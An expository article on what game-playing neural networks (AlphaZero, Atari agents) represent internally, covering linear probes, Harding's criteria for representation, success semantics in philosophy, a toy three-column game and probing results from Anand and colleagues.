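# What game-playing neural networks represent: evidence from Atari, chess, Go and Sokoban agents, and whether their internal states can be true or false

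## Game-playing agents and three questions about their internal states

A game-playing agent is a computer system that has learned, through training, to choose actions in a game that earn more reward. Since the mid-2010s, such agents have learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen image alone and have overtaken the best human players at Go and chess. Each agent is built around an artificial neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training and not from a programmer. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle of that chain stand for, or whether they stand for anything.

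Researchers have nonetheless found patterns in those numbers that correspond to facts about the game, such as the height of a ball on the screen, a threat to a queen, or a move that the agent will play two turns later. How to interpret these findings is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one. A number that rises and falls with the ball might be the agent's estimate of where the ball is, which could be mistaken. Or it might merely correlate with the ball's position, as a shadow's length correlates with the time of day, in which case it would make no sense to call it mistaken.

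### How an agent learns a game

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. At each step the agent receives the state of the game (the screen, or the position on the board), picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, along with the next state. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, the reward is the points for each brick. Chess agents usually get nothing until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. ("State" here means the situation in the game. An agent's *internal* state is a different thing, the numbers inside its network.)

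Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, and not just at the next reward. Many set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps after the next reward counts for about 0.37 of a point. An action that earns nothing immediately can still lead to a high return, so a chess agent can learn to sacrifice a piece.

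A policy network maps the current input to probabilities over actions. A value network estimates the expected outcome from the current position. Some Atari agents have only a variant of the value network, which estimates a return for each button press, and they press the button with the highest estimate. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters of all these networks by small amounts, so that actions with good results become more probable and estimates move closer to what happened.

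AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), uses one network to output both move probabilities and a value estimate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version in detail. It learns by self-play, without human games. Before each move in a training game, tree search, a procedure outside the network, tries out sequences of moves and replies and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. After 800 simulated lines, the system usually picks the move that the search visited most often, though early in each game it samples moves for variety. Positions from the finished games are stored, and training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value estimate comes closer to the final result. The network can learn from the search's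 choices because it plays a little better with search than without it.

The training signal in this loop consists of moves and results, with no reference to pins, threats or king safety. This makes AlphaZero a good test case for McGrath and colleagues, because earlier networks with features that humans could recognise had learned from human pictures, text and labels, and might have picked up human concepts from those.

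Most work on the internals of such agents examines the network with the search switched off. One reason is that the search needs little decoding, since programmers wrote it and the lines it considers are stored in memory as an explicit list of moves. The network's workings are learned, and nobody can read them directly. McGrath and colleagues, who studied chess, said they wanted to examine the "intuitive" side of play rather than the deep calculation. Switching off the search also ensures that any sign of looking ahead comes from the network itself. But AlphaZero is superhuman with its search, so findings about the network alone describe only one component of the superhuman player, and the search might have caught a threat that the network misses.

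### Pixels and boards

Whether a discovery inside an agent is interesting depends on the agent's input. An Atari agent receives pixels. Commonly, the screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels and the four latest frames are stacked, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The input is then 28,224 brightness values, none of which alone gives the ball's position. If the agent's play depends on where the ball is, the network has to compute the position from these values.

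A chess network's input already identifies each piece and its square. AlphaZero receives a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Twelve of them cover the current position, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Other grids record repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. The stack also includes the seven preceding positions, for 119 grids in all. Go networks receive stones on a 19-by-19 grid in much the same way. A researcher who recovers a white knight's square from inside a chess network has therefore learned only that the network preserves that part of its input. It is more useful to look for facts that must be derived from the input, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it) or how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.

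McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "the side to move has both its bishops" returns 1 or 0, while a mobility score returns a number on a continuous scale. Under this deliberately loose definition, the input already determines the value of every concept. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a network can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The same holds for Breakout, where the pixels completely determine the ball's position.

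A network can change the form of the information it receives. McGrath and colleagues compare an ordinary photograph with an encrypted copy, which contains the same information but is useless to a viewer without the key. The reasonable question about a layer is therefore whether a fact has become *easy to extract* there, and testing this requires a probe of limited ability.

### The linear probe

A neural network consists of layers of units. For a given input, each unit has a numerical value called its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, h. In networks built for images and boards, the units of each layer are arranged in a stack of grids called channels, which all cover the same squares. The network computes each channel by applying the same pattern detector at every square. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 such layers, each with 256 channels over the 64 squares,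 or 16,384 activations. It computes both its policy and value outputs from the last of these layers.

A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict some fact from h. The method spread through research on language, and Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews its uses there together with its shortcomings. The usual choice for game-playing agents is a linear probe:

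prediction = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The prediction is b plus the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. For yes-or-no facts, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability.

Suppose a layer has three units, and a probe for "the queen is under attack" has weights w = (0.8, −1.0, 0.4) and bias b = −0.5. In one position the activations are h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0). The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the probe classifies the queen as probably attacked. In another position h = (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The sum is 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.4, and σ(−1.4) is about 0.20, so the probe classifies the queen as probably safe.

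McGrath and colleagues took positions from a large archive of human games, computed the true value of each concept with a chess program, and fitted the probe's w and b on up to 100,000 positions per concept, leaving the network unchanged. A probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in its examples, so they added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and tested the probe on positions not used in fitting. If the probe does well on those positions, the concept is decodable from that layer.

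A linear probe is useful because it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. A large, flexible probe could learn to compute whether the queen is under attack from any layer that still contains the board, so its success would reflect the probe's computation more than the network's.

### Information, use and error

A successful probe may lead researchers to claim that the network *represents* the attack on the queen. In machine learning that can mean very little, since engineers often call any intermediate activation a representation. *Use and usability* (2026) ranks concepts of representation by how much they demand. On the least demanding one, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Philosophers of cognitive science usually use a stricter concept. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025)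 explains, they take a representation to be an internal component whose function is to carry content about things outside the system and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. Content is what the state is about, or what it represents as true.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this richer notion into three criteria that researchers can test on neural networks: Information, Use and Misrepresentation. Each is a stronger claim about the network than the one before. Her examples are language models, but the framework also applies to game-playing networks because it requires only a system, a range of inputs, a measure of how good the outputs are, and a layer between input and output.

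*Does the state carry information about the fact?* In Shannon's sense, it does if knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the fact. Suppose the queen is under attack in half of all positions, so there is one bit of uncertainty, and a probe on one layer is right 90% of the time whether or not the queen is attacked. The probe's answer leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the layer carries at least 0.53 bits about the attack. A good score on unseen positions is therefore enough evidence for Information. Harding adds that the information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. A single vector such as (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

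*Does the system use that information?* It might not. AlphaZero's input includes a count of the moves played so far, and a trace of that count could persist through many layers without affecting the choice of move. A probe cannot detect this, because it measures only what the activations correlate with, not what they cause. Harding's test for Use is an intervention, which is a change to the activations while the network runs. The experimenter removes the information about the attack, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse.

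*Can the state be wrong?* Misrepresentation requires a state that normally correlates with attacks on the queen but, in a particular position, leads the later layers to process a queen attacked by a bishop as if she were safe. If nothing in a network varies with attacks on the queen, the network will blunder queens because it has no representation of those attacks, not because it misrepresents them. To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes moving the activations towards the correct value and checking whether the output improves. Checking the output matters because a probe can wrongly return "safe" for a queen under attack even when the network represents the attack correctly in a form the probe cannot detect.

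The criterion is meant to explain failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost carries out an algorithm. The network produces the same internal result for two inputs that the algorithm would distinguish, and it gives the wrong answer for one of them. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the two inputs as the same. Other cases are less clear. In a later version of her paper, Harding notes that an error can come from a fault in a system's earlier layers, or from inputs unlike those it usually receives, even when every part is working normally. Theories of content disagree about whether the second kind of error is misrepresentation. This disagreement matters for game-playing agents because researchers provoke many of their most striking failures with positions that would never come up in ordinary play.

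Not everyone treats Misrepresentation as a separate requirement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops it, arguing that accuracy alone does not explain success. For example, a driver who stays on the highways does well with a map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for their purposes, because any model that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value.

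Both objections are compatible with internal states being wrong, but neither explains what being wrong consists in. A thermometer shows how hard this is to explain. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) lists thermometers among the standard examples of things that carry information, and a linear formula converts the column's height to a temperature, which serves as a linear probe. If the column stands at 20 millimetres at zero degrees and rises 2 millimetres per degree, then temperature = 0.5 × height − 10. If sunlight then heats the bulb and raises the column to 90 millimetres, the formula gives 35 degrees even if the room is at 20. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so. By that standard, the column carries no information about the room, rather than false information, but it still carries information about the bulb.

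Using a reading to guide action does not obviously settle what the reading is about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is willing to grant that a thermostat has a very simple representation of the current temperature and a goal temperature. But if the sun warms the sensor and the heating stays off in a cold room, we can say either that the thermostat is wrong about the room or that it is right about its sensor and was mounted in a bad place. The correlations and the wiring are the same under both descriptions, so something else has to determine which of the two temperatures the state is about before it can be true or false. According to success semantics, this depends on what the resulting actions would need in order to succeed.

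## Success semantics: truth conditions from the success of actions

Success semantics grew out of one paragraph by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. Suppose a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is tied to poison, and not to some other property of the caterpillars, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken is passing up food. More generally, if p is a necessary and sufficient condition for certain actions to be useful, we may call those actions a belief that p, and the belief is true if p holds.

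Ramsey thought an exact analysis would be very difficult, and he set the chicken example aside because his subject was beliefs that people express in words. At the end of his paper he was certain that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely on its causes and effects, "but of nothing more definite".

Under success semantics, what the state of the thermostat in the sun is about, and whether it is true, depend on the thermostat's goal. If the goal is a warm room, leaving the heating off succeeds only if the room is already warm, so the state is about the room and is false on a cold day. If the goal is a warm sensor, the state is about the sensor and is true. Much of the later debate is about where goals come from.

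### Belief as a guide to successful action

The philosopher Jamie Whyte developed Ramsey's remark into a general theory in a series of papers that began in 1990. On his account, a state is the belief that P if it is disposed to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P. Whyte thus treats a belief as an inner state, whereas Ramsey identified it with the behaviour itself, and he defines success as the fulfilment of desires. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, points out that Ramsey offered his account only for simple beliefs like the chicken's, while Whyte meant his to cover every belief.

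The main example in *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) shows how the definition works. Someone believes that there is water in a flask. The belief leads her to drink from the flask if she is thirsty, and to pour its contents on a small fire if she wants to put the fire out. Juice would also have dealt with the thirst, and sand with the fire, but water guarantees success in both cases. A state's truth condition therefore becomes narrower as the state can combine with more desires.

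In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), David Papineau takes a belief's truth condition to be the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. He ties truth to success because truth helps explain why actions succeed. Suppose a woman walks to the corner shop because she wants chocolate and believes that walking there will get her some. Her desire and belief explain the walk even if the belief is false, but its truth becomes relevant when we explain why she ends up with chocolate.

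The guarantee covers all actions based on beliefs of that type, so a single lucky success does not make a belief true. González de Prado Salas gives the example of a traveller who wrongly thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast.

### Where desires get their content

A desire also has content, since it is a desire *for* something. On the obvious definition, which mirrors the one for belief, a state is a desire for some outcome if it combines with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about that outcome if those beliefs were true. Truth and the satisfaction of desires are then each defined in terms of the other, which Papineau compares to solving a single equation with two unknowns.

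Whyte solves this problem by starting with basic desires whose content we can identify without mentioning beliefs. An outcome is the content of a basic desire if it makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to the outcome. Eating, for example, ends hunger and makes the eater more likely to do the same thing when next hungry. A blow to the stomach might also end hunger, but it would not reinforce the behaviour that led to the blow. The contents of basic desires then fix the truth conditions of some beliefs, which in turn fix the contents of the remaining desires.

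Whyte saw that imitation cherries could satisfy and reinforce someone's desire for real ones if she could not tell the difference. He therefore counted an outcome as what she desired only if it would go on satisfying and reinforcing the desire however much her perception improved. But it is hard to explain why the ability to tell a cherry from a fake is relevant here, and the ability to see subatomic particles is not, without already knowing that the desire is for cherries.

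The philosopher Jake Chandler objects to Whyte's next step because finding a belief's truth condition requires the satisfaction conditions of all the desires the belief could combine with. The basic desires are only some of these, so the contents of the others remain unexplained.

Papineau doubts that either half of Whyte's test picks out what people want. Satisfying a desire doesn't always end it, since eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and people often lose a desire because they cannot satisfy it. He argues that reinforcement doesn't identify what people want either, because he has bought chocolate at the corner shop many times without coming to want visits to the shop for their own sake. He proposes instead that a desire is for the result that explains why natural selection, or selection through learning, favoured it.

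### True beliefs and failed actions

An action usually depends on several beliefs, so the truth of one of them cannot guarantee success. Someone who rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard will still not find them if she is wrong about where the cupboard is. Papineau replies that we should work out the truth conditions of all the agent's beliefs together, like a set of simultaneous equations. Nanay gives an example in which beliefs B₁, B₂ and B₃ together produce action A₁, while B₁, B₄ and B₅ produce A₂. The content of B₁ is then whatever condition guarantees that A₁ succeeds when B₂ and B₃ are true, and that A₂ succeeds when B₄ and B₅ are true. Every further action that involves B₁ adds another equation that its content must satisfy.

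Obstacles that the agent has never thought about pose a harder problem. In 1994, Robert Brandom argued that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. Someone looking for cookies may correctly believe that they are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte answered that people also act on a belief that nothing stands in the way. The locked door makes this "no-impediment" belief false, so one of the beliefs behind the failed action was false.

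Brandom replied that this rescues the principle by making it trivial. Nanay turns the point into a dilemma about what a no-impediment belief is. If it is a belief that people need in order to be motivated to act, the problem is that people can act without one: someone can set off for the cupboard without believing that it is unlocked, as long as they don't believe that it is locked. People also attempt things that they think have only a fair chance of working. If a no-impediment belief is instead whatever belief has to be added for success to follow, then success follows only because we defined the belief that way.

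González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality is hasty, because comparing different actions based on the same belief is still informative. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might cook pasta in it, which will fail if the pasta is rotten. He might also use the water to mark 100 °C on a thermometer, which rotten pasta would not affect. Salt in the water would make the mark inaccurate but would not ruin the pasta. The comparison lets us remove "the pasta is not rotten" and "the water is not salty" from the content of the belief.

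He argues, however, that this procedure never finishes. Both projects would fail if very low air pressure made the water boil at a much lower temperature, or if somebody knocked over the pot. However many actions we compare, they may all depend on some further condition that intuitively isn't part of the belief. He expects the problem to be worst for young children and animals, which can do only a few things with any one belief.

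He also examines two repairs. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel proposed that people implicitly believe that there are no obstacles, in the sense that succeeding would immediately justify them in believing it. But this supplies the belief only when the action succeeds, and the theory needs a false belief when the action fails. Simon Blackburn gave up the claim that true beliefs guarantee success, and used truth to explain success that is not accidental. But a bird's success in catching an insect depends on the state of the air as well as on where the insect is, and which of these we mention depends on what we want explained. These objections seem to me to leave a gap in the theory, but they do not show that the link between truth and success is unimportant. González de Prado Salas expects any satisfactory account of representation to include that link.

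### Partial beliefs and guided movements

So far each belief has been all or nothing. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (Tang 2014) describes Ida, who believes p with a strength of 0.5. She is offered a free bet that pays $500 if p is false. Ida wants money, so she accepts, and her action succeeds if p is *false*. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes her half-belief that p a belief that not-p.

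Defenders of the theory reply that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if the agent held the belief fully. Papineau likewise restricts his analysis to full beliefs and decisions made without uncertainty. Tang finds the reply unsatisfactory. One awkward consequence is that the content of Ida's state depends on actions that a different, stronger state would cause. This matters for game-playing agents because their outputs come in degrees. A policy network may give one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and its internal state may have no full-strength version.

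Nanay responds to the objections by restricting the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight, or the hand will go to the wrong place with the wrong grip. Nanay argues that such states are not beliefs. Someone who throws a basketball while wearing goggles that shift the view to the left will miss at first and then adapt. When the goggles come off, she misses again until she readapts. Her beliefs about where the basket is stay the same as she readapts, but the state that guides her throw changes.

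He also replaces the guarantee with a probability. A correct pragmatic representation makes success more likely than an incorrect one would:

P(success | correct) > P(success | incorrect)

This has to hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, a requirement meant to deal with the problem of many beliefs. The apple might still explode when touched, but that no longer refutes the theory, because a correct belief about the apple's position only has to raise the chance of success.

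González de Prado Salas replies that too many conditions make success more likely. A frog shoots its tongue at a fly that it represents as being at a certain point. The shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is at that point, but also if the fly is slightly to the right of it (the tongue might stray), or merely somewhere in the frog's hemisphere of the Earth. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because "the fly is there and no leaf is in the way" raises it more than "the fly is there". The content would then include the absence of obstacles, a condition that Nanay had removed from the theory.

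### What could play the role of desire in a game agent

To apply success semantics to a game-playing agent, we need an internal state that might be a belief, something that plays the role of desire, an action that results from them, and a condition under which the action succeeds. The actions are moves or button presses, and probes and interventions can suggest candidates for the belief, but it is much harder to identify something that plays the role of desire.

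Reward, the obvious candidate for a desire, fits only half of Whyte's account of basic desires. It reinforces the behaviour that led to it, but scoring a point in Breakout does not make any motive go away, and the agent carries on as before. Reward also cannot be what combines with a belief to cause the agent's next move, because it is not a state of the network and a trained agent can play without receiving any.

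Success semantics faces a further difficulty if, as Papineau suggests, an animal that learned only by reinforcement would come to want the reinforced behaviour itself. If a Breakout agent wants only to move its paddle left at certain moments, then moving left satisfies that desire wherever the ball is, so the truth condition does not involve the ball.

A value estimate, unlike reward, is inside the network. In agents that press the button with the highest estimate, it directly determines the action. But an estimate of the return can be too high or too low, which makes it look more like a belief about how the game will go than a desire. It would then need a truth condition of its own, which would bring back the circularity Whyte was trying to avoid. When researchers run AlphaZero's network without search and take its moves from the policy output, the value output does not affect the choice.

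The training objective, usually a high expected return, gives a standard of success that does not depend on interpreting the agent's states. However, the objective describes how the agent was trained, and the agent may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with high returns in training. The standard is also hard to apply to single actions, since an agent can make a good chess move and still lose the game forty moves later. We could call a move successful if it improves the expected result, but that depends on how both sides would play afterwards. And since AlphaZero's network is trained to match the search's choices, it would succeed by that standard even when it copied one of the search's mistakes.

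The agent may also have nothing that deserves to be called a desire. Papineau contrasts people with insects, whose built-in routines serve short-term needs but hardly respond to new information. People can work out new ways to get what they want, such as going to a new confectionery shop round the corner, and he takes this as part of the evidence that they have beliefs and desires. An agent that has learned one game with one goal may offer little evidence of this kind. The practical solution is to stipulate what counts as success, such as catching a ball, and accept that any contents we derive are relative to that choice.

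### A ball in one of three columns

In an invented game, a ball drops down the left, middle or right column of a small screen. The paddle starts each round under the middle column. Before the ball lands, the agent moves the paddle left, moves it right, or leaves it where it is. The agent gets a point if the paddle is under the ball when the ball lands.

Suppose the trained network has three internal states, which we can call A, B and C so that the names do not presuppose what they are about. An experimenter puts the network into each state in turn and finds that A makes the paddle move left, B makes it stay, and C makes it move right. If success means catching the ball, the truth conditions follow:

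| Internal state | Action it causes | The action succeeds if and only if | Truth condition of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Move left | The ball lands on the left | The ball will land on the left |
| B | Stay | The ball lands in the middle | The ball will land in the middle |
| C | Move right | The ball lands on the right | The ball will land on the right |

Suppose the ball drops on the right, but a flicker at the left edge of the screen puts the network into state A. The paddle moves left and misses. State A is false, because its truth condition is that the ball will land on the left. The trigger doesn't affect this truth condition, because the theory derives a state's content from the action it tends to cause. Even if flickers were so common that A usually occurred when the ball was on the right, A would still mean "left" and would usually be false. A probe relies on correlation,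 so it would classify A as a sign that the ball was on the right.

The network can miss the ball even when its state is true. If the ball lands on the left while the network is in state A, but the paddle jams, then A is true and the action still fails, as in Brandom's example of the locked cupboard.

The table also depends on the agent's goal being to catch the ball. If the goal were to dodge it, the same network making the same moves would succeed by moving left whenever the ball landed in the middle or on the right, and A would mean "not on the left".

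Giving the agent a second goal does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose the network also has an internal switch, and each state causes one action when the switch is up and another when it is down:

| Internal state | Action with switch up | Action with switch down | Ball's landing place if up is "catch" and down is "dodge" | Ball's landing place if up is "dodge" and down is "catch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
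| A | Move left | Move right | Left | Right |
| B | Stay | Move left | Middle | Left |
| C | Move right | Stay | Right | Middle |

On the first interpretation, state A with the switch down sends the paddle right to avoid a ball on the left. On the second, it sends the paddle right to catch a ball on the right. True states always lead to success under either interpretation, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which is correct. This is Papineau's equation with two unknowns, and solving it requires an independent fact about the agent's goals. The training record could provide one, if it showed that the agent earned points for catches when the switch was up and for dodges when it was down.

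### Several conditions that guarantee the same success

Even with the goal fixed, the original three-column game does not determine a unique truth condition for A. If balls always fall straight down and the controls always work, then whenever the ball will land on the left, it is also in the left column now, the pixels showing it are on the left of the screen, and moving left will earn a point. Each of these conditions guarantees that moving left will catch the ball.

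More than one condition can meet Whyte's requirement that a belief's truth condition guarantee the action's success. Even "the ball will land on the left and the round has an even number" meets it, since that also guarantees that moving left will catch the ball. Ramsey's stricter requirement, that the condition be both necessary and sufficient for success, rules out such additions. But if paddles can jam, the necessary and sufficient condition for moving left to succeed is just that moving left will succeed. González de Prado Salas accepts that success conditions can identify instrumental contents like this one, but doubts whether we can derive contents about ordinary facts, such as the ball's position, from them.

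Nanay's probability test is no more selective. Moving left always works when the ball lands on the left and never works otherwise, so the condition "the ball lands on the left" raises the probability of success. But so does the vaguer condition "the ball lands on the left or in the middle". If the ball is equally likely to land in each column, moving left works half the time when this condition holds and never when it doesn't.

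A second use for state A would help. Suppose A also makes the agent point a camera left, and that the agent gets a point if the ball is in the picture at that moment. Suppose too that a gust of wind can blow a ball out of its column, and ignore lucky gusts that blow one in. The two actions then succeed under these conditions:

- Catch: the ball is in the left column now, no gust moves it, the paddle works, and the game does not freeze.
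- Picture: the ball is in the left column now, the camera works, and the game does not freeze.

Both actions succeed only if the ball is in the left column now and the game does not freeze. Comparing their success conditions eliminates those about the gust, the paddle and the camera, and favours the ball's present position over its landing place. It does not eliminate the condition that the game keeps running, because a freeze would ruin both actions. Even this limited comparison is impossible for the original agent, which can only move its paddle.

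A programmer can list everything that might go wrong in a simple game, which is harder to do for a kitchen. But the regularity that keeps this list short also makes the candidate truth conditions hard to tell apart. If no ball ever swerves, we can't tell from catches and misses in ordinary play whether A is about where the ball is or where it will land. A researcher can test this by adding a gust of wind, but the theory then has to count the agent's behaviour in games it was never trained on. González de Prado Salas warns that there is no settled way to extend an agent's dispositions beyond those it actually has, and that different extensions would give its states different contents.

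## Decoding object positions from Atari agents

A real Atari agent has hundreds or thousands of activations, whereas the agent in the three-column game has only three internal states. A researcher first has to find out which facts about the screen those activations encode, and the ball's position is the obvious one to start with.

Much of the published evidence comes from networks that do not play the games, either image encoders trained without any reward or world models, which predict the next screen. A ball's position may be decodable from these networks but not from the policy network of an agent that plays well.

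### Labels from the console's memory

To fit and test a probe, a researcher needs the true position of the ball in tens of thousands of frames. The Atari 2600 console makes this feasible because it has only 128 bytes of working memory. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for testing agents on these games, points out that those bytes must hold the complete state of a game, including where every object is. The software lets researchers read the bytes at every step but doesn't label what each one stores.

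Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) supplied the labels in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used annotated versions of the games' program code to identify about 300 variables in 22 games. Pong has six: the vertical position of each paddle, the two coordinates of the ball, and the two scores. The variables for Breakout include which bricks are still standing.

Memory bytes are imperfect labels because a game may store a position as an offset from an anchor point or pack several quantities into one byte. *OCAtari* (2023), a later toolkit for extracting objects from Atari games, therefore had to process the bytes further. A low probe score may come from an awkward label rather than a poor representation. This problem matters less when comparing two networks on the same labels.

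Each encoder turns a single full-size frame into 256 activations. Anand and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a separate probe for each variable on 35,000 frames, then tested it on 10,000 others. The probe is a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the 256 values a byte can take and outputs the value with the largest sum.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose the ball is at height 80 in 100 of the test frames. The probe outputs "80" for 50 frames, and 40 of those are correct. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8 and its recall is 40/100 = 0.4. F1 is their harmonic mean:

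F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

This is a strict test because the classifier treats the 256 values as unrelated categories. If the ball is at 80, an output of 81 is just as wrong as an output of 200.

### Scores of encoders that never play

The study's main aim was to introduce ST-DIM, a way of training an encoder without rewards or labels. The encoder learns to match a frame with small patches of the next frame and to reject patches from other moments. To do this well, it has to register whatever changes from moment to moment in each part of the screen, but it never chooses an action.

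The table below shows the mean scores across the 22 games on frames from a player that pressed buttons at random. The second column covers only balls, missiles and other small objects.

| What the probe reads | All variables | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always outputs the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| An untrained network with random weights | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| An ST-DIM encoder | 0.68 | 0.51 |
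| An encoder trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Even an encoder trained on the correct answers has difficulty locating small objects. An encoder trained to predict the pixels of the next frame does worse, scoring 0.31. Anand and colleagues explain that a ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out of the prediction barely increases the training loss.

In Boxing, the training objective strongly affected what a probe could find. The game's screen includes a clock. An older method called CPC also trains an encoder to match moments that belong together, and the encoder can nearly solve that task just by reading the clock. A probe on the CPC encoder scored 0.79 for the clock and only 0.19 for the player's horizontal position. ST-DIM has to match individual patches, most of which don't contain the clock, and a probe on its encoder scored 0.92 for the clock and 0.56 for the position.

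### What an untrained network can do

In the table, an untrained network with random weights scored 0.44, compared with 0.68 for ST-DIM and 0.14 for guessing. Training therefore accounts for only 0.24 of ST-DIM's 0.54 improvement over guessing. Anand and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself explains the untrained network's score. Even pattern detectors with random weights respond differently when a large object moves, and a probe that combines 256 activations can often recover the object's new position. On small objects such as balls, the untrained network scored 0.19, barely above guessing.

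Agents can also play well with random encoders. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes agents whose encoders kept their random starting weights while only the later layers learned. All five Pong agents finished with scores between +16 and +20, out of a maximum of +21. Three Breakout agents scored 221, 303 and 351, against 388 for an agent with a trained encoder. The Pong agents needed at least 8.9 times as much training as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero, so training the encoder still helps a great deal. But a random encoder evidently preserves the information that expert Pong requires in a form that later layers can learn to use. The networks were small, and the Breakout scores came from an easier version of the game without random repeats of the agent's actions.

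Showing that training made an agent represent the ball requires a baseline, which is the same probe's score on the same network before training. This comparison separates what the network learned from what its architecture and input already provide.

A probe's high accuracy does not rule out that the probe itself did the learning. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this in research on language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

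The real task might be to say whether the ball is in the upper half of the screen. The control task assigns each possible height a random "yes" or "no" label that stays the same in every frame. If a layer contains a number that increases with the ball's height, a linear probe can solve the real task with a single threshold, but it cannot predict the random labels from that number. A large, flexible probe could do both, so its selectivity would be low.

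### Probes of agents trained by reward

The encoders in the table above never played the games. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also report probing agents that did. They trained one agent per game for 50 million frames with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Each agent's network is the same kind of encoder followed by two linear layers, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. The probes took as input the encoder's output for frames from the agent's own games, in which some actions were random.

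The agents' features scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames and 0.11 for guessing the most common value. The agents scored lower than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids, and scored higher only in Tennis. The last column below gives the scores for the same kind of encoder trained on the labels.

| Game | Agent's mean game score | Most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent | Trained on labels |
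|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The agents' skill does not explain the pattern. The Pong agent's features scored 0.09 although it won by the maximum margin, while the Tennis agent's features scored 0.66 even though it lost on average. The Tennis features also scored higher than those of the encoder trained on the labels.

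Anand and colleagues call these results "preliminary" and ask for a thorough investigation of other policies and models. They tested one algorithm and one layer. For the agents they tested, though, the results are evidence against the common claim that Atari agents encode the positions of objects. The benchmark's high scores don't support that claim, because they belong to encoders trained for other purposes.

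The Pong agent's moves depend on the screen only through its 256 feature activations, so those activations must contain whatever information about the game it uses to choose a move. But choosing a move may not require the ball's exact position. The agent in the three-column game could catch every ball with only three states, and a probe that classifies the ball into one of 256 positions would fail on it. A Pong agent might similarly need only to represent whether the ball is above or below its paddle. It might not even need that, since some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

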